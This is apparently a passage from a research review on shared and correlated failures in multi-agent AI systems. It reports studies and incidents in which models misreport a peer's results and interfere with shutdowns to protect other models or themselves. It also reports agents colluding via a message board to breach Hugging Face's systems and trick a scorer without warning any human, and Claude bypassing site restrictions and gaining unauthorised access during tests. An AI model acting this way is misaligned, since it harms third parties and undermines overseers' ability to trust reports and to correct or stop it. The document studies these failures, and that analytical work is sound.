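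All the agents in each group were copies of the same model, so the experiments don't show how a mixed group would behave. But different models' biases were mostly positively correlated across the 100 pairs, and more strongly within model families than between them. Mixing models would therefore only partly cancel their biases.

In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed identical agents on a square grid, had them respond to their neighbours, and estimated separately how much the neighbours and the agents' own bias contributed. In the models he tested, bias dominated. Agents may therefore agree because they inherited the same preference, rather than because they conformed to each other. These results may differ from De Marzo's because each agent saw 49 opinions in De Marzo's groups and only a few on the grid. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent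 LLM Debates* finds that debating models also move to a shared bias once their conformity passes a threshold, which depends on their initial bias and on how random their answers are.

### When a group recovers

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, studied agents that reviewed security alerts and either passed them to a person or dismissed them. They replaced some of the agents with a committed minority that always favoured dismissal. The remaining agents dismissed more alerts while the minority was present, but their average behaviour moved back towards its original level after the researchers removed or replaced the minority.

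This fits the condition on β. A group can have two stable positions only if, somewhere along the curve, a rise of ten percentage points in the others' support raises an agent's own chance of agreeing by more than ten points. In Magistrali and Shani's fitted model, the increase was at most about nine points, but the range of uncertainty includes values above ten. Both studies can therefore be right about their own groups, and a developer would have to measure how agents respond to one another to know which result to expect.

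Such measurements may be practical. Magistrali and Shani used records of the group's normal operation to forecast how far a committed minority would move it, and in three tests the forecasts were accurate to within one percentage point. Testing agents alone was less informative. A lone agent dismissed two nearly identical alerts at rates 4 percentage points apart, but in a group the rates were 28 points apart and in the opposite order. Letting agents read one another's reasoning could make them respond less to the minority, but in ambiguous cases it also made them dismiss more alerts when no minority was present.

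The experiments used one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the agents were told that they would gain points by matching their partners. The results show how a group behaves when it has a reason to conform, but give little evidence of how much the agents would conform without that instruction.

### Changing agents' values in a simulated community

Groups can also differ in what their members value. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a community of 25 agents, all running on GPT-4o. The agents worked in three factories, used about one unit of resources a day and died if they ran out. They could talk, share resources, create new residents or attack one another. A successful attacker killed the victim and took its resources.

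The researchers told all the agents to prize or reject one of ten values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They checked the effect with a questionnaire that scores each value from 1 to 6.

| Instruction | Questionnaire score before and after | Effect on the community |
|---|---|---|
| Reject benevolence | 5.5 to 1.2 | Rapid collapse |
| Reject security | 5.0 to 1.2 | Rapid collapse |
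| Reject conformity | 4.8 to 1.1 | Little change |
| Reject tradition | 3.7 to 1.1 | Brief boom, then a stable population |
| Prize power | 3.2 to 6.0 | Lasting low population |

Rejecting conformity and rejecting security changed the scores by almost the same amount, but only one of them destroyed the community. This agrees with the earlier calculation in which the harm from a common shift depended on whether the shift was along an important dimension. The community did better when its agents rejected tradition, so moving away from a model's usual values is not always harmful.

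Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of agents with a given instruction from none to all in steps of a quarter. The community's outcomes often changed sharply somewhere between a quarter and three quarters of the agents, depending on which value the instruction concerned. Rejecting benevolence also meant that a smaller loss of agents could lead to collapse. The gap between the population the community tended to return to and the level below which it collapsed shrank from 19 agents to about 5. The exact thresholds are uncertain because there were only three runs at each share.

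Each agent in these experiments either received an instruction or did not, so the experiments did not vary the size of the shift in values separately from the share of agents who had it. The results therefore do not show whether a small shift in every agent is worse than a large shift in a few. The experiments also did not include a community whose agents' values varied randomly around the usual ones. Comparing such a community with one whose agents had all shifted equally far in a single direction would directly test how the effects of random variation differ from those of a common shift.

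Selfish agents still cooperated. Communities in which more agents valued power had more betrayal and deception, but also somewhat more cooperation, as one would expect if systems with different goals can form coalitions. GPT-5 counted these behaviours, and the researchers found no errors in the 30 samples they checked by hand.

The agents' values were set by prompts, which limits what these results can show. The instruction to reject benevolence told agents to ignore others' needs and pursue their own advantage, in a world where they could gain by killing a neighbour. GPT-4o's ruthless behaviour shows that it can follow such an instruction. The useful finding is what happens to a community when many members follow it. Values instilled by training might be weaker, less consistent or harder to notice. Resources were also deliberately scarce, and a community with plenty of resources or a working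 police force might survive the same change. A model from the French company Mistral produced similar patterns, so they are not peculiar to GPT-4o.

### Whether models protect one another

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models on routine tasks, such as assessing another model's work, in which following the instructions would lead to the other model's shutdown. The models were not prompted with any values and were told only how their past interactions with the other model had gone. All eight sometimes acted to protect the other model, for example by misreporting its results or interfering with the shutdown.

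The rates at which models protected another model varied widely, reaching 99% in some conditions. They were highest when the records described the other model as a trusted partner, but models also protected ones that had been uncooperative. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that the presence of another model also affected how models responded to their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in 31% of trials on average when another model was present and in 1% when none was. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to openly refuse the task and argue that the shutdown was unethical.

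The eight models come from six companies, so a shared ancestor is an unlikely explanation, and the result is some of the best evidence that separately trained models can act in the same unwanted direction. The cause is less clear. Potter and colleagues suggest that models might be playing a role, repeating patterns of human loyalty from their training text, overgeneralising from their training against causing harm, or expressing a real preference for keeping models running. *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), from the researchers' institute at Berkeley, describes the behaviour as models developing goals of their own. Of these explanations, only a real preference for keeping models running would give them a common interest against the people in charge.

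An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, provides evidence against models having a loyalty specific to other AI systems. It repeated the main tests on five models and mostly confirmed that models do more to protect better partners, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI system with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested, protection of the employee did not differ significantly from protection of the AI system. This result fits imitation of human loyalty or excessive harm avoidance better than solidarity among machines. But the replication didn't establish the cause, and models might protect people and other models for different reasons.

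Larger models in the Qwen3.5 family generally showed less of the behaviour. In OLMo-3-7B, another open model, the total rate hardly changed over three stages of training, at about 16%, 18% and 15%, but the form of the behaviour changed. The model tried less often to save a copy of another model, and more often behaved well only when supervised. Measuring only the copying attempts would have overstated how much training reduced the behaviour.

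The behaviour is a problem for plans like Drexler's, in which AI systems check each other's work, because a monitor that inflates another system's marks is inaccurate whether it does so out of misplaced kindness or to gain an ally. But the remedy depends on the cause. If models are trying to prevent what they see as harm, developers might get more honest assessments by not telling a monitor what will happen to a system that fails. If models want AI systems to survive, they may look for other ways to help them. All these scenarios were artificial, and some models may have suspected this, so the rates are poor estimates of how often models would behave this way in real use.

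### How keeping agents separate could do harm

Making agents less alike or keeping them apart would guard against some of these failures, but separate agents can do worse than a single one. This could happen, for example, when users each have their own agent but share a limited resource.

Suppose, for example, that ten people share a computer, and each extra job is worth 1 to the person who runs it but slows everyone's work, at a loss of 0.3 per person. An agent that serves one user runs the job because that user gains more than they lose. If all ten agents do this, every user ends up 2 worse off. An agent serving all ten would count the total loss of 3 and not run the job. Each of the ten agents does exactly what its own user wants, and the users may want quite different things from the computer, yet they are all harmed in the same way. A single agent avoids this, but every user then depends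 on it, so any error in its values would affect all ten.

Agents working on the same job could also do worse than one agent if each left problems for the others to deal with. As an invented example, suppose an agent working alone checks for a certain danger 90% of the time, but each member of a team of five does so only 30% of the time. If the members decide independently, at least one checks in 83% of cases, so the team is only slightly worse than the single agent. If they are copies that all reach the same conclusion about whether another agent will check, at least one checks in only 30% of cases. Five similar agents may therefore provide much less protection than five independent ones, even when none of them wants anything harmful.

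Naming one agent as safety lead or having a coordinator publish a safety specification reliably helped the teams, but group chats and mutual critique did not. A named lead cannot assume that safety is another agent's job, even if every agent in the team is a copy of the same model.

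## Shared failures seen outside planned experiments

Shared failures also occur in products that people already use and in tests that go wrong. Evidence from these cases is harder to interpret because nobody arranged a comparison, as researchers do in an experiment by choosing the systems and the task.

### Cases that every service gets wrong

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined commercial services that classify text, images and speech. They measured how often every available service gets the same case wrong, which they call systemic failure.

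The data came from an earlier audit, which ran services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon on eleven sets of test cases between 2020 and 2022. Each task had three services. If their errors were independent, the share of cases that all three got wrong would be the product of their error rates.

| Test cases | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
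|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Facial expressions (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

On all eleven sets, the observed share was higher than independent errors would produce. On the reviews, the other two services both failed on about 59% of the cases that the best service got wrong, compared with about 2.7% if errors were independent. These figures count recordings, images and reviews, so they don't measure how many people every service fails.

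Improvements to individual services did little to reduce shared failures. When one service improved, only about 10% of its gains were on cases that both of the others got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have improved on. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service stopped misjudging 78 reviews that all three services had got wrong, but it started misjudging another 78 that the other two already got wrong.

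Services may fail together because some cases are inherently hard. They failed together more often on faces whose expressions human labellers disagreed about, but they also did so on some faces that almost all labellers agreed on. In a simple model with only easy and hard cases, about a quarter of the cases would have to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average to produce the observed pattern. Toups and colleagues expect that shared training data or components also contribute, but they knew too little about the commercial services to test this.

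People also fail on the same cases. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists' results were more alike than those of two AI models. However, the models' shared failures depended on skin colour. On the darkest skin, the models were both wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than if their errors were independent, compared with 1.5 points less often on the lightest skin. The dermatologists' shared failures did not differ significantly by skin colour. Replacing varied human judgement with several AI models might therefore concentrate shared failures on one group, even if the total number stayed the same.

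Later audits of language models found a similar excess of shared errors, including between models from different developers, as in the study by Kim and colleagues.

### An update that reached every user

When many people use one model, its developer can expose them all to the same fault within a day. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. It said the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Selection for approval had shifted every copy of the model in the same way. Because the fault came from a single update, OpenAI could remove it everywhere by restoring the old version.

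### Agents that joined an intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated during a cybersecurity test made contact with one another, and many joined an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed which agents took part. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

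OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the intrusion. The share that took part depends on whether one counts all the agents launched or only those on the message board.

| Agents counted | Number | Share that took part |
|---|---|---|
| Active on the board during the attack | 533 | over 90% |
| In contact through the board at any time | about 1,200 | about 58% |
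| Launched | tens of thousands | under 4% |

The 533 had all been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some may have joined only briefly. Some of the 1,200 had stopped running before it started.

The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to pass their test, not to harm Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, so they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several. It found that 97 hoped to learn about the scorer or gain access to it, 25 were following another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. They also relied heavily for their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models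 involved in the attack.

Agents often recognised that the intrusion was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

None of the 1,200 agents warned a human. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, while others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of warning a human, the probability of no warnings would have been 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about 6 in a million. Either the chance was much smaller than 1%, or the agents' choices were strongly correlated. This is discouraging for plans that rely on one member of a group reporting the others, although nobody had given these agents a reward for reporting or an obvious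 way to do it.

### Why the share that joined is not a correlation

Once they were in contact, almost all the agents seemed willing to join the attack. Of the 700 that took part, about 95% were instances of an internal OpenAI research model and about 5%, or 35 agents, were instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident therefore provides much less evidence about Sol than about the research model, and none about how other companies' models would have behaved.

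The agents had many different tasks, but almost all of them would have benefited from information about the scorer. This fits the argument that systems with different goals may cooperate because they need the same things to achieve them. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others, which is hard to explain by self-interest. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from one another.

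The 90% is the rate of joining in one situation, not a correlation of 0.9. Correlation describes how far agents' choices go together across many situations. Suppose each agent has a 90% chance of joining and decides independently. About 480 of the 533 would join, give or take about 7, but the correlation between their choices would be zero. Suppose instead that the agents all respond to the same small details, so that about 90% join on half of such occasions and almost none join on the other half. Their choices would then be highly correlated. Either population could have produced the July figures, and only a record of many similar occasions could distinguish them. Occasions when almost no agent joined would be less likely to be investigated.

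The agents also faced the same tasks. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of these are impossible to complete as intended, and the impossible tasks led agents to search widely for ways to cheat. This common cause of failure lies outside the models, so giving the same tasks to more varied models might not have removed it.

Agents also influenced one another. They read about others' progress and received requests for help, and participation rose steeply within hours. The rise could reflect conformity, as seen in experiments with groups of agents, or copies of one model reacting separately to the same news. Researchers could test this by showing new copies the same opportunity with and without messages saying that others had joined. Influence also restrained one agent, which asked the board whether it should email a real person and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this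 would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access).

Agents found the board mostly by looking for ways around their tasks, so those on it were not a random sample of the agents OpenAI launched. Suppose only a tenth of all the agents would be willing to join an attack, but a willing agent is about 80 times as likely as an unwilling one to find the board. Then about 90% of the agents on the board would be willing, compared with 10% of those launched. The investigators studied only agents that had used the board, so nobody knows how strong this effect was or how many of the other agents would have joined if they had found it.

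### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases, in most of which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. During tests and everyday work inside the company, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

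Anthropic judged that the behaviour had minimal real-world impact and was much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier in the year. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

These actions look like a common shift towards finishing the task. As in the July incident, agents kept going when the permitted route was closed.

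A list of incidents can make scattered errors look shared. Suppose half of Claude's mistakes at restrictions are pushing on when it should stop, and the other half are stopping when it could have continued. Pushing on may leave traces on other people's websites, while stopping leaves only an unfinished task that nobody is likely to investigate. A list of unintended actions would then contain only cases of pushing on, even though the errors were balanced. To find out whether the errors tend in the same direction, somebody would have to sample occasions when Claude met a restriction and record both kinds of mistake, along with the times it behaved correctly.

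### Counting the cases where nothing happened

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, and its records may show how the behaviour developed. To estimate how common the behaviour is, researchers also need to count the occasions when it could have happened but did not.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other incident as severe.

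The four incidents involved seven runs, because four runs of one test attacked the same target and count as one incident. Each run involved a single instance, and Anthropic found no coordination. The rate of such behaviour depends heavily on which cases one counts.

| Cases counted | Rate of serious harmful action |
|---|---|
| All 481 million transcripts | 7 runs, or about 1 in 69 million |
| The 141,000 transcripts in the first search | 6 runs, or about 1 in 23,500 |
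| Simulated repeats of one incident, with Claude Mythos 5 | about 80% |

In most of the 481 million transcripts, Claude probably had little opportunity to attack a real system, so the lowest rate would understate how often it does so when it can. The simulation overstates this, because Anthropic designed it to recreate a situation in which Claude had already misbehaved. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30% of the repeats, so the tendency was weaker in them but still present.

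The four incidents involved four different Claude models, but the tests were a common cause, as in the July incident. The same outside company had built all the tests, and in each one the internet was mistakenly left accessible although Claude was told it was not. The incidents therefore need not reflect a fault shared across the Claude lineage.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was able to compare models more directly. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models with open internet access. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Claude Mythos 5.

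| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The models' behaviour differed much more here than in the July incident, so a difficult test and an open internet connection do not make every model overreach equally often. The other five models never overreached, but this is weak evidence that they are safe because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that overreaches in 20% of runs would still have about a 13% chance of not overreaching in any of nine runs.

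AISI warns that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. In several runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by exceeding the permitted limits, although some agents exceeded them even with correct instructions. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore not independent observations, and 43 separate trials might have produced a different rate.
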